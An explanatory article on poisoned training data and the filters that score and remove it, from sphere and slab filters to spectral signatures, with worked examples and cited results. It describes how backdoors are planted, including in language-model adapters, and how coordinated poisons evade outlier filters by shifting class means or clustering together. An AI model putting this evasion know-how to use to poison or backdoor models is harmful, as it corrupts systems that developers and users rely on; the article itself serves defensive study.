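# Filtering poisoned training data by outlier scores, loss and training dynamics

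## What poisoned training data is and how a filter works

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training examples. The attacker adds or alters examples so that the trained model makes errors that serve the attacker. Adding bad examples can be easy. If a company trains on user data, an attacker needs only a user account, as Steinhardt, Koh and Liang noted in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017). *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned images, by buying expired web domains that the collection still pointed to. Around 2016, real attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam classifier, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025).

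A poisoned point, or poison, is a training example that an attacker added or altered. All other examples are clean points, and the poisoning rate is the fraction of the training set that is poisoned. A filter gives every training point a suspicion score and deletes the most suspicious ones before the final model is trained.

### How a few points move a model

A classifier learns from pairs (x, y), where x is an input such as a photograph and y is its label. For each pair, a loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly the model with parameters θ predicts y from x. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all n examples:

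θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Each point carries the same weight, 1/n, but some points affect the model more than others. If the model is a single number θ and the loss is the squared distance to each data point, the best θ is the mean. Ninety-nine points at 0 and one at 1,000 give a mean of 10, and an attacker who can choose any value for the last point can put the mean anywhere. Real inputs have limits, so attackers usually need more than one point, though sometimes not many more. Steinhardt and colleagues raised the test error of a film-review classifier from 12% to 23% by adding 3% poisoned data, even though the defender was removing outliers.

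A neural network is trained in small steps, each following the average of the per-example gradients, which are the parameter changes that would improve the fit to each example. Gradients from clean examples point in many directions and partly cancel, while gradients from poisoned examples add up if they all point the same way. If the poisoned examples teach something unrelated to the clean data, such as how to respond to a red square in the corner of a picture, the clean data does little to counteract them.

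### What the attacker wants

Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to raise the model's error on ordinary inputs. NIST describes an early case in which attackers padded spam emails with long runs of words from legitimate mail. A spam filter that learned from these emails began to flag legitimate mail, until the filter was no longer worth using.

Targeted poisoning tries to change a model's output on one or a few chosen inputs without affecting the rest. For example, someone caused a ransomware family to be misclassified by submitting many similar but not identical samples of it to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. A whole family is a fairly broad target; research attacks often pick a single test image.

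A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern that the attacker planted in the poisoned training examples. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual example of a small sticker that makes a traffic system read a stop sign as "go".

A drop in test accuracy tends to reveal indiscriminate poisoning, but not the other two types. Han and colleagues ran four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, using 500 poisoned images in each attack. The undefended models classified about 95% of ordinary test images correctly. When the images carried the trigger, the models assigned between 90% and 94% of them to the class the attacker had chosen.

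Poisons differ in their labels as well as their goals. A dirty-label poison has a label that is wrong for its content. For example, an attacker might stamp a red square on a picture of a horse and label it "dog". A clean-label poison has a label that a human would accept. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto pictures of cats and kept the label "cat". Models trained on those pictures were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, but they suit an attacker who does not control the labels. In malware research, for instance, anyone can submit a file, and antivirus engines then label it.

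### Score, cut, retrain

Nearly all filters follow the same procedure. The defender computes a score s(x, y) for every training point, with higher values for more suspicious points. The defender then chooses a cut-off, which can be a threshold τ or a removal fraction such as the top 5%, deletes every point beyond it, and trains the final model from scratch on the remaining set {(x, y) : s(x, y) ≤ τ}. Training from scratch matters because any model used to compute the scores may already have learned the attack.

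*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tests a filter that deletes a fixed fraction of the training data for CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. Deleting the most suspicious 10% of a poisoned caption dataset and retraining reduced the attack's success rate to below 1% for all but two triggers. For a simple patch trigger, deleting 1% was enough. The right fraction therefore depends on the attack, which the defender may not know.

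Lin and colleagues set a threshold instead. They train a preliminary model briefly on the suspect data, add random noise ε to each image J times, and record how far the predicted class probabilities p move:

Δ(x) = (1/J) Σⱼ maxₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + εⱼ)|

A trigger keeps the model's prediction stable, so predictions change less for poisoned images than for clean ones, and low values of Δ are suspicious. The defender sets the threshold using a separate set of clean images, picking the value below which only a small, chosen share of them falls.

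Scores differ in what they require. Some use only the point itself and its relation to other points, sometimes measured with a network trained on other data. These take little compute. For example, *SAGE* scores 50,000 images in four minutes. Many others need a model trained on the suspect data, because they use its loss, its per-example gradients or its representations (the vectors of internal activations it produces for an input). The most demanding scores need a record of how the loss or the prediction on each point changed over the whole training run.

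When a score depends on a model trained on the suspect data, the attacker can influence the score, which may help or hurt the filter. The noise test above works only if the preliminary model has already learned the trigger, but an average computed from poisoned data may have shifted towards the poisons.

### What the defender knows

A realistic defender has the data and controls the training, but knows little else. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender does not know whether the data contains poison, how much there is, what type it is, or which class it targets. They do allow the defender a small trusted set for comparison, with 30 verified images per class.

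When the poisoning rate is unknown, a filter can delete too little data or too much. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) poisoned 20% of an image-text dataset and deleted a fixed 5%, which could remove at most a quarter of the poisons. The attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time. With a removal fraction that adapted to the data, the success rate fell to 4%. But the same adaptive filter deletes between 5% and 20% of the data even when none of it is poisoned. Results can also vary with the random training seed. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports a filter that flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 clean images under two seeds, and none under three others.

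A trusted set helps with calibration if it is actually clean. Han and colleagues cite earlier tests in which five defenses that rely on such a set all failed when less than 1% of it was poisoned. Careful checking by eye may not keep poisons out, since professional annotators in the same earlier work missed over 86% of the poisons that had altered pixels and correct labels.

### Counting hits and misses

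Suppose 1% of the 50,000 points in a training set are poisoned, and a filter removes 90% of the poisoned points along with 5% of the clean ones.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Clean points | 2,475 | 47,025 | 49,500 |
| All points | 2,925 | 47,075 | 50,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of poisons that the filter removes, here 450/500 or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of clean points that it removes, here 2,475/49,500 or 5%. Precision is the share of removed points that are poisons, here 450/2,925 or about 15%. Precision is low because clean points outnumber poisons 99 to 1, so 5% of the clean points is many more points than 90% of the poisons. For precision to reach 50%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. The filter is still far better than chance, since removing 2,925 points at random would catch about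 29 poisons.

Definitions vary between papers. *SAGE* defines the "false-positive rate" as the share of removed images that are clean, which would be 85% in this example rather than 5%.

The defender can't tell from any of these numbers whether the attack still works. To find out, the defender has to retrain the model and measure the attack success rate, the share of attacked test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. When the attack has a single target image, researchers repeat the whole experiment and count the runs in which the attack succeeds.

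Han and colleagues report results for a real attack, also with 500 poisons in 50,000 images. They used gradient matching, a clean-label targeted attack that succeeded in 95% of runs without a defense. The rates below are calculated from their average counts over 20 runs.

| Filter | Removed | Poisons among them | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
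| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 96% | 0.8% | 54% | 5% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 8% | 0.4% | 17% | 10% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 10% | 1.9% | 5% | 40% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 12% | 41% | 0.3% | 5% |

SAGE had an advantage because it started from 22 verified examples, including two confirmed poisons. EPIC, which drops points that are isolated in gradient space, gave an odd result. It removed 40% of the data and caught fewer poisons than deleting the same amount at random would have, yet it matched the lowest attack success rate. These rates need caution because, with 20 runs, the difference between 5% and 10% is one run. Accuracy also fell by nearly five percentage points after Deep k-NN deleted less than half a percent of the images. Such a small deletion is unlikely to explain that drop, so the defended and undefended models probably differed in more than their data. Part of the drop in attack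 success may have the same cause.

### Why removing most poisons may not be enough

The filter in the worked case left 50 poisons behind. Whether that is few enough depends on how many the attack needs, and an attack's success rate often rises steeply over a narrow range of poison counts. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports such a rise for small add-on modules that adapt a language model. With 5 poisons, the backdoor did not work. With 15 and 20, the most effective trigger worked 28% and 53% of the time, and with 25 it always worked. Cutting 500 poisons to 50 would not weaken an attack that followed this pattern.

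The attack may still succeed even though the 50 poisoned examples now make up only 0.1% of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that, in the language models it tested, attack success depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples, almost regardless of the amount of clean data. For image classifiers, Khaddaj and colleagues mention attacks on web-scale datasets that need only about 100 examples.

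Direct tests show that an attack can still succeed after a filter removes most of the poisons. Li and colleagues caught 91% of the poisons in one attack on an image-text model, but the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate control, deleting only the detected poisons left attack success at 79%, while deleting all of them brought it to 1.6%. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a filter for spoken commands removed 99% of the poisons but left 54, and a few dozen can sharply raise attack success in that system.

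Other attacks are more fragile. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 30% of runs to 10%. A true positive rate therefore means little unless we know how many poisons the attack can lose and still succeed.

### The assumption underneath

Every filter of this kind relies on the assumption that poisoned samples must differ measurably from clean data to change the model. NIST says more cautiously that poisoned samples are "typically different" from regular ones. The assumption is best treated as a hypothesis, and it is demanding because the difference must exist, some score must detect it, and the gap must be wide enough that too few poisoned samples fall below the threshold for the attack to work.

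A decent argument in its favour is that a working poison set must affect the model in some unusual way, because a few hundred points that taught the model only what clean points teach would not change it. Li and colleagues tested this by weakening five attacks while keeping the number of poisons fixed. The stronger the attack, the further its poisons lay from clean data on features meant to reflect that unusual effect. But at a threshold that flags 5% of clean examples, the best single feature caught 90% of the poisons in one attack and 28% in another.

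Khaddaj and colleagues argue the opposite. The hats in their example are a plausible feature of cat pictures, and some triggers work without any poisoned data. For example, adding a tennis ball to an image can be enough to make a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, label it "tennis ball". They argue that if nothing is known about how clean data should look, a defense cannot distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature, and that every defense has to assume something about the data or the attack. I think the two positions are compatible, since a set of poisoned examples can have an unusual effect on training even if no single example looks unusual.

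Filtering is also difficult because rare but legitimate examples differ from most of the data, as poisoned ones do. Lin and colleagues tested activation clustering, an established filter, on a digit dataset. Its true positive rate fell from 62% when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest to 0.1% when it was 200 times the size.

How well a filter works also depends heavily on the score it uses. Yang and colleagues tested eight filters against up to twelve backdoor attacks on three image datasets. On every dataset, each filter missed more than a fifth of the poisons in at least one attack. On CIFAR-10, a filter called Confusion Training caught every poison with a faint overlaid pattern but none of those whose trigger was a slight reduction in colour depth. SPECTRE, which looks for unusual directions in the representations, caught 98% of the colour-depth poisons, though the researchers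 had given it the target class and the number of poisons.

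## Distance from the class centre: sphere and slab filters

A simple way to score a training point is to measure how far it lies from the average of its class. A picture labelled "7" that looks nothing like the average 7 is suspicious. Steinhardt and colleagues built two filters on this idea, the sphere and the slab, and worked out how much damage an attacker who knows about both can still do. Neither filter needs a trained model. Each uses only the inputs, the labels, a mean for each class and a threshold, so their failures are fairly easy to understand.

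### The two filters

Take a problem with two classes, where each input x is a vector of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel. Let m be the mean of the inputs that share the point's label, and m′ the mean of the other class. The sphere filter keeps the point if

‖x − m‖ ≤ r

where ‖x − m‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance from x to m. The slab filter keeps it if

|(x − m) · (m − m′)| ≤ s

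The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The slab filter measures how far a point lies from its own class mean along the line through the two class means. Displacement perpendicular to that line does not affect the score. The score multiplies the distance along the line by the distance between the means, so the furthest a point may lie from its own mean along the line is s divided by the distance between the means. Each class can have its own r and s. Steinhardt and colleagues keep a point only if it passes both filters.

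In a two-dimensional example, the positive class has mean (2, 0) and the negative class has mean (−2, 0), with r = 2.8 and s = 8. For a point labelled positive, m − m′ is (4, 0), so the slab score is four times the distance between the point's first coordinate and 2. The slab filter therefore keeps positives whose first coordinate is between 0 and 4.

| Point labelled positive | Distance from (2, 0) | Sphere, r = 2.8 | Slab score | Slab, s = 8 |
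|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0) | 2.5 | keeps | 10 | removes |
| (2, 4) | 4 | removes | 0 | keeps |
| (1, 2.5) | 2.69 | keeps | 4 | keeps |
| (−2, 0) | 4 | removes | 16 | removes |

The point (−0.5, 0) is fairly close to its class mean but lies past the midpoint between the classes, so only the slab filter removes it. The point (2, 4) is far from its class mean in a direction perpendicular to the line between the two means, so only the sphere filter removes it. Both filters remove a typical negative example with a flipped label, at (−2, 0). The point (1, 2.5) passes both, and neither filter limits how many copies of it an attacker can add.

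The sphere filter gets weaker as the number of features grows. Suppose features vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. With d features, a typical clean point lies about √d from its class mean, which is 1.4 for two features and 28 for the 784 pixels of a small digit image. The sphere has to be that wide to keep typical clean points. But a clean point's distance of 28 comes from small deviations in all 784 directions, while an attacker can move a poison that far in one direction. If the class means are 4 apart, a poison can lie far beyond the other class and still pass the filter. The slab filter is useful because clean points still vary by only about 1 along the line between the means, so the defender can set a tight limit along that line without removing many clean points.

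The filters also remove clean data, and the thresholds determine how much. In one illustration, Steinhardt and colleagues set both thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean points. Each filter alone then removes 30% of the clean data, and the two together remove between 30% and 60%, depending on how many points both would remove. Their analysis assumes that losing these points barely changes the trained model. That is more plausible for thousands of similar digits than for a dataset where the unusual examples matter.

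### When the poisons move the mean

The filters described so far use the means of the clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues call such a filter an oracle. Defenders cannot build one in practice, because they do not know which points are clean. A data-dependent filter instead estimates the means from the whole training set, including the poisoned points.

Suppose there are 100 clean positives with mean (2, 0), and the attacker adds 30 poisons at (−1, 0), labelled positive. An oracle removes all 30, since their distance from the true mean is 3 and their slab score is 12. But the first coordinate of the estimated mean is

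(100 × 2 + 30 × (−1)) / 130 ≈ 1.31

The poisons are now 2.31 from the mean of their class, which is inside the sphere. Their slab score has fallen to 2.31 × 3.31 ≈ 7.6, which is also within the limit, because the positive mean has moved towards the poisons and the gap between the two class means has shrunk from 4 to 3.31. A clean positive at (3.9, 0), which passed both tests before, now has a slab score of 8.6, so the filter deletes it.

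Adding k poisons at one spot to a class of n clean points multiplies the distance from that spot to the class mean by n/(n + k). Five poisons per 100 clean points shorten the distance by about 5%, and 30 shorten it by 23%. With the thresholds used here, 8 poisons at (−1, 0) are enough to pass the sphere filter, and 27 are enough for the slab filter.

The attacker can also turn the slab. Its direction is the line between the two estimated means, so poisons that pull one mean sideways tilt the line. Suppose the sphere has a radius of 7, because data with many features need a wide one, and s is still 8. If the attacker puts 30 positive-labelled poisons at (−3, 0), beyond the negative mean, their slab score is 10.9 and the filter removes them. If the attacker puts them at (−3, 6) instead, the positive mean moves to about (0.85, 1.38), and the sum inside the slab score becomes

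(−3.85 × 2.85) + (4.62 × 1.38) ≈ −4.6

The score is 4.6, well under the limit, and the distance to the estimated mean is 6.0. The poisons now pass both tests, even though they are further from the clean positives than before and still on the far side of the negative class. Steinhardt and colleagues found this kind of attack on real data, where almost all the poisons were at one point and rotated the slab enough to pass the filter.

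### Attacks on linear classifiers

Steinhardt and colleagues tested the combined filters on linear support vector machines (SVMs). A linear SVM gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features of an input and predicts the class from the sign of the total. With labels y = +1 or −1, its loss is

ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y θ·x)

This hinge loss is zero for a point well on the correct side of the boundary and grows steadily as the point moves to the wrong side.

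The attacker in these tests knows the filter and all the clean data, and can add points but not change existing ones. The attacker finds the point with the highest loss among those the filter would keep, adds it, updates the model and repeats until reaching the limit on poisoned points. This attack did more damage than two simpler ones, one that copies clean points with their labels flipped and one that adjusts the poisoned points by gradient descent.

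MNIST-1-7 contains handwritten 1s and 7s. Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from a network trained on other images. IMDB is the set of film reviews mentioned earlier, with one feature for each word. The table counts poisons per 100 clean points, so 30 means a poisoning rate of 23%.

| Dataset | Clean points | Features | Poisons per 100 clean | Means in the filter | Test error before | Test error after |
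|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 30 | true | 1% | 4% at most |
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 30 | estimated | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 30 | true | 1% | 4% at most |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 30 | estimated | 1% | 22% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 3 | true | 12% | 23% |

On the two image datasets, nearly all of the damage came from estimating the class means from poisoned data. When the filter used the true means, none of the attacks tested succeeded, even with almost 4,000 poisoned points among the digits. With estimated means, an SVM that had been nearly perfect misclassified 40% of the digits, compared with about 50% for random guessing. But with 5 or fewer poisoned points per 100 clean ones, both datasets stayed fairly safe even when the means were estimated.

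The IMDB result is more worrying because the attack succeeded with only 750 poisoned reviews, even against an oracle defence that knew the true class means. Better estimates of those means would therefore not have helped. The worst-case test error could also be higher than 23%, because word counts must be whole numbers and the researchers could only find approximately optimal reviews.

The paper also computes an approximate upper bound on the damage that any attack can do to a filtered model. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) later gave exact guarantees for standard training procedures.

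### Why dimension and class separation decide the outcome

A poison does harm only if fitting it makes the model worse on clean points. On the image datasets, when the filters used the true class means, the SVM fitted the poisons almost perfectly and still classified clean images well. The classes were far apart and the filters kept each poison close to the class it was labelled as, so one boundary could fit both the poisons and the clean images.

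These filters are much less effective on film reviews. Most of the 89,527 words have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. Each irrelevant word enlarges the permitted region without increasing the distance between the class means. The slab doesn't help much because it limits only one direction, and the attacker can use the others. An attacker can combine words that rarely occur together in clean reviews, so the clean data provide little evidence against the weights the model learns from the poisoned reviews.

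Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, measured these factors on several datasets. They attacked linear SVMs with no filter, using 3 poisons per 100 clean points, and recorded the most damaging of four attacks. They then measured three lengths along the direction of the clean model's weights: the distance between the class means (separation), the standard deviation within the classes (spread), and the width of the region where the attacker may put poisons. In the table below, Adult is a census dataset and Enron is a collection of legitimate and spam emails.

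| Dataset | Test error without poison | Rise in error, in percentage points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ width of permitted region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

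Datasets with well-separated classes and a small permitted region are much harder to poison. Both ratios seem to matter. Dogfish has better separation relative to spread than MNIST 4–9, but its permitted region is much wider relative to the separation, and poisoning did slightly more damage to it. The error rate before poisoning is a poor predictor of the damage. When Suya and colleagues removed the emails closest to the decision boundary from Enron, the clean error fell to 0.2%, but poisoning still added 33 percentage points. Adult's high ratios are slightly inflated because the researchers computed the ratios only on test points that the clean model classified correctly. They stress that these are correlations, although they proved that the same factors control the damage in a simplified model with one feature.

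As the table helps to show, sphere and slab filters shrink the permitted region but can't move the classes apart. When Suya and colleagues applied both filters to Enron, the ratio of separation to the width of the permitted region rose from 0.01 to 0.11, while the ratio of separation to spread stayed at 1.18. The attack still raised the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without a filter, so the filters prevented only about a fifth of the damage.

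### Filters built on clean data

A defender with a trusted set can compute the class means from it and leave the rest of the data out of the calculation. The attacker then can't move the means. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied filters of this type for models that update after every new example. In their setting the model is a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability. Each example that passes the filter changes its parameters by

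θ ← θ + η c y x

where η is the learning rate and c is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model fits the example badly. Each update therefore pushes the parameters in the direction of yx. An attacker who can choose yx freely can steer the model anywhere, so the important question is which directions the filter leaves open.

In the plane example, the positive mean is 2 from the origin and the sphere has a radius of 2.8, so the sphere contains the origin. The attacker can place short vectors all around the origin, label them positive and use them to push the parameters in any direction. Wang and colleagues proved that a simple attack can then get close to any target model, with the number of poisons needed growing only with the logarithm of the required precision.

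If the slab is tightened slightly, to s = 7, permitted positives have a first coordinate between 0.25 and 3.75, and permitted negatives have one between −3.75 and −0.25. The first coordinate of yx is positive in both cases, so every update raises the model's first weight. An attacker can't reverse that weight with any number of poisons, but can still attack the second weight. When the researchers call a defense "hard" to attack, they mean that an attacker can't produce a particular target model, which does not rule out other kinds of damage.

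They tested this on four datasets with a target that reversed the clean model's weights. The slab was the strongest of the three filters they tried and could block the attack while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean points. The weakest filter limited the length of x, which always allows points in any direction.

In a more realistic test, the attacker supplied 10% of the stream at random positions and tried to cause errors throughout. The slab filter again worked best. Filtering by distance from the class mean worked better than limiting length on three datasets but not on IMDB, which had the highest error rates under every filter. The researchers compressed each IMDB review to 100 features, fewer than the 784 in their two image datasets, so the number of features alone can't explain why IMDB is so easy to attack.

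The number of features can still be decisive when each clean example gives the model information about only a few of them. Wang and colleagues proved this with two artificial problems, in which the only filter is a limit on the length of x and the attacker may add one poison per ten clean examples. The first problem has a single feature whose sign gives the label, so any clean example is enough to learn the whole rule. The attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples. The second has 10,000 features, and each clean example involves just one of them. With over 99% probability, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

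The best thresholds in the experiments usually kept 70% or 90% of the clean points. Looser thresholds let the poisons work quickly, while tighter ones deleted so much clean data that the model learned slowly. Deleting far more data in response to a suspected attack may therefore make things worse.

All of this depends on the trusted set. Slight contamination broke the trusted-set defenses that Han and colleagues mention, but a class mean is less sensitive, since one poisoned point among 100 moves it by only a hundredth of that point's distance from the clean mean. Sampling error could be a bigger problem. With 784 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 30 clean points would typically be about 5 away from the true mean. That exceeds the gap of 4 between the classes in the plane example, so the slab's direction could be badly wrong. Real pixels are strongly correlated,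 which makes the error less serious, but a few dozen verified examples may still be too few.

### Later use

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, rejected both filters as unviable because of the IMDB result, whereas Wang and colleagues considered the slab filter potentially very effective. The evidence supports a narrower view than either, that the slab filter is useful when the classes are well separated and the defender has clean means. The filters also don't apply to the models Müller and colleagues studied, which predict a number, such as a drug dose, and so have no class means for a filter to use.

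With neural networks, defenders can measure the distance between representations instead of raw inputs. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) tests such a filter against clean-label targeted attacks on a model that the defender fine-tunes with 500 images, 50 per class. Removing the 10% of each class furthest from the class mean stopped the attacks completely. When the attacker used ten poisons, the filter had to remove 90 images, or 18% of the data. Poisons shift the class mean more when classes are small, because a few extra poisons are a large share of the class.

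Lists of defenses still routinely include distance from the class mean. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026), for example, includes it among the usual ways to filter poisons. Sphere and slab filters now serve mainly as baselines, and strong attacks get past them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to evade these and other common filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, and the malware attack in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) still succeeded 86% to 90% of the time after sphere and slab filtering.

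Some poisons are suspicious because they are too close to a mean. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) studies an attack that blends real examples of one class and gives the result the label of the other. Blending averages out the variation between examples, so the poisons cluster around the mean of the class they were blended from. In data with many features, the sphere can miss them entirely. With 784 independent features and class means 4 apart, as before, such a poison would lie about 4 from the mean of its labelled class and a typical clean point 28 away, so the sphere would rank the poison among the most normal points in the dataset.

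Gulciftci and Gursoy therefore reversed the test and flagged points that lie too close to the mean of the other class. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this caught every poison and flagged no clean points. But they designed the rule after looking at where this one attack puts its poisons, and an attacker who knew the rule could put them somewhere else.

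## Neighbours, subspaces and learned features

The mean of a class may not resemble its typical members. Some people write 7 with a crossbar and others without, so the average 7 looks like neither version, and an ordinary 7 may lie further from it than a poison does. Other outlier scores compare each point with its nearest neighbours, or with the main directions in which the data vary, instead of with the class mean. Defenders can compute these scores on raw inputs, but many later filters use representations from a neural network, where some poisons stand out far more clearly.

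### Two scores for raw inputs

The k-nearest-neighbour score, or k-NN score, is the distance from a point to the k-th closest of the other training points, x₍ₖ₎:

s(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖

Suppose k = 5, so each example's score is the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. If an attacker places one poison 10 units from the nearest clean point, its score is at least 10 and the filter removes it. If the attacker places six identical poisons there instead, each has five copies at distance 0, so its score is 0, the lowest possible. Five poisons would not be enough, because each would have only four copies and its fifth-nearest neighbour would be a clean point. The defender can choose a larger k, but doesn't know how many poisons there are. With a large k, small groups of unusual but legitimate examples also get high scores.

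The SVD score assumes that clean data lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. Neighbouring pixels in a digit image tend to change together, for example, so a few dozen directions can describe most of the variation in 784 pixels. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions that account for most of the data's total squared length. If the columns of V are the top directions, the score is the length of the part of x that they can't reproduce:

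s(x) = ‖x − VVᵀx‖

Groups of poisons can defeat this score too. Suppose 1,000 clean points have a total squared length of 100,000. A few strong directions account for 94,000 of that, and twelve weak directions account for 500 each. The defender builds V from the strongest directions, keeping just enough to leave out no more than 5% of the total. One poison of length 10 in a new direction adds only 100, so its direction stays out of V. The poison scores 10, while a typical clean point scores about 2. But thirty such poisons in the same direction add 3,000, which ranks that direction above every weak clean one, so it enters V and all thirty poisons score 0.

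### When the poisons are coordinated

Koh and colleagues tested five scores on linear SVMs: distance from the class mean (L2), slab, k-NN with k = 5, SVD, and the loss of a preliminary model. Each filter deleted the highest-scoring 5% of each class. The attacker could add up to 3 poisons per 100 clean points. The defender used only one filter at a time, but the attacker needed a single set of poisons that raised the test error under every filter.

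None of the older attacks in the test got past the filters. Attacks designed to evade the filters raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data, from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews and from 1% to 8% on Dogfish, but barely changed it on MNIST-1-7. The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to what a typical attacker would achieve.

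The k-NN and SVD filters contributed almost nothing. One of the new attacks did as much damage while evading them as it would have done without them. The L2 filter was essential, because without it nothing limits how far away a poisoned point can lie, and the slab filter lowered the error by a few percentage points. A k-NN score depends on only a few nearby points, so a few extra points can change it completely, whereas adding 3% poisoned data hardly moves a class mean.

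Outlier detectors work well on independent errors, such as typing mistakes or sensor faults, because these rarely land close together. But an attacker chooses all the poisons together and can place them near one another, so that each makes the others look normal. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't prevent this, since the poisons don't have to be identical. A filter that catches attacks designed without it in mind may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who expects it.

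### Why a network's features separate what pixels do not

In 2018 two groups began looking for outliers in a network's internal activations. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) poisoned 10% of each MNIST class and tried to separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones by clustering. Clustering the activations of the last hidden layer raised F1 to 99.96%, from 15.8% when they clustered the raw pixels. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and true positive rate, so it is high only when both are high.

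A small trigger changes only a few of the thousands of numbers in an image, and ordinary differences in pose, lighting and background are much larger. But training strengthens a classifier's response to any feature that helps predict the label. If a grey pixel in one corner always comes with the label "bird", the network learns to respond strongly to it.

Chen and colleagues give another reason for dirty-label poisons. A stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit" still looks mostly like a stop sign. The network must represent stop signs and speed limits differently to classify clean examples, so the poison's activations remain partly those of a stop sign. It has much less need to separate the varieties within a class. To check this, the researchers merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and added poisons made from 4s, 5s and 6s. The poisons' activations lay close to those of clean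 4s, 5s and 6s, while the merged digits were much less well separated from one another.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which the representations of a class vary most. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the representation R(x) of every example. For each class, the defender computes the mean representation R̂, subtracts it from every example's representation, and finds the top singular direction v of the result. The score of example i is its squared displacement along v:

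τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)²

The defender assumes an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring examples from each class, and retrains the model from scratch.

The method assumes that the poisons in a class form a small group whose mean lies far from the clean mean. If poisons make up a share ε of the class and the two means are a distance D apart, the poisons add ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between the means. When this addition is large enough, v points roughly along that line. Tran and colleagues proved that the score separates the two groups almost completely if

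D² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. When 10% of the class is poisoned, the means must be about 7.7σ apart for the guarantee to hold, and when 1% is poisoned, about 24.5σ. The method can work at smaller distances, but the formula shows why rare poisons are harder to find.

The tests of the filter used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, with 250 or 500 poisons in the target class. The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the rate at which a network trained on clean data makes the same mistake.

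| Poisons | Number | Attack success before | Poisons left | Attack success after | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes labelled "bird" | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Planes labelled "bird" | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cars labelled "cat" | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cars labelled "cat" | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Cats labelled "horse" | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

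The filter missed the most poisons where the network had learned the backdoor least well. For the planes and cars, the trigger was a single recoloured pixel, and 250 examples were not quite enough for the network to learn it reliably. The poisons left behind did little harm after retraining. The filter still worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class to increase the variation among clean examples. It failed when they applied it to raw pixels instead of learned features.

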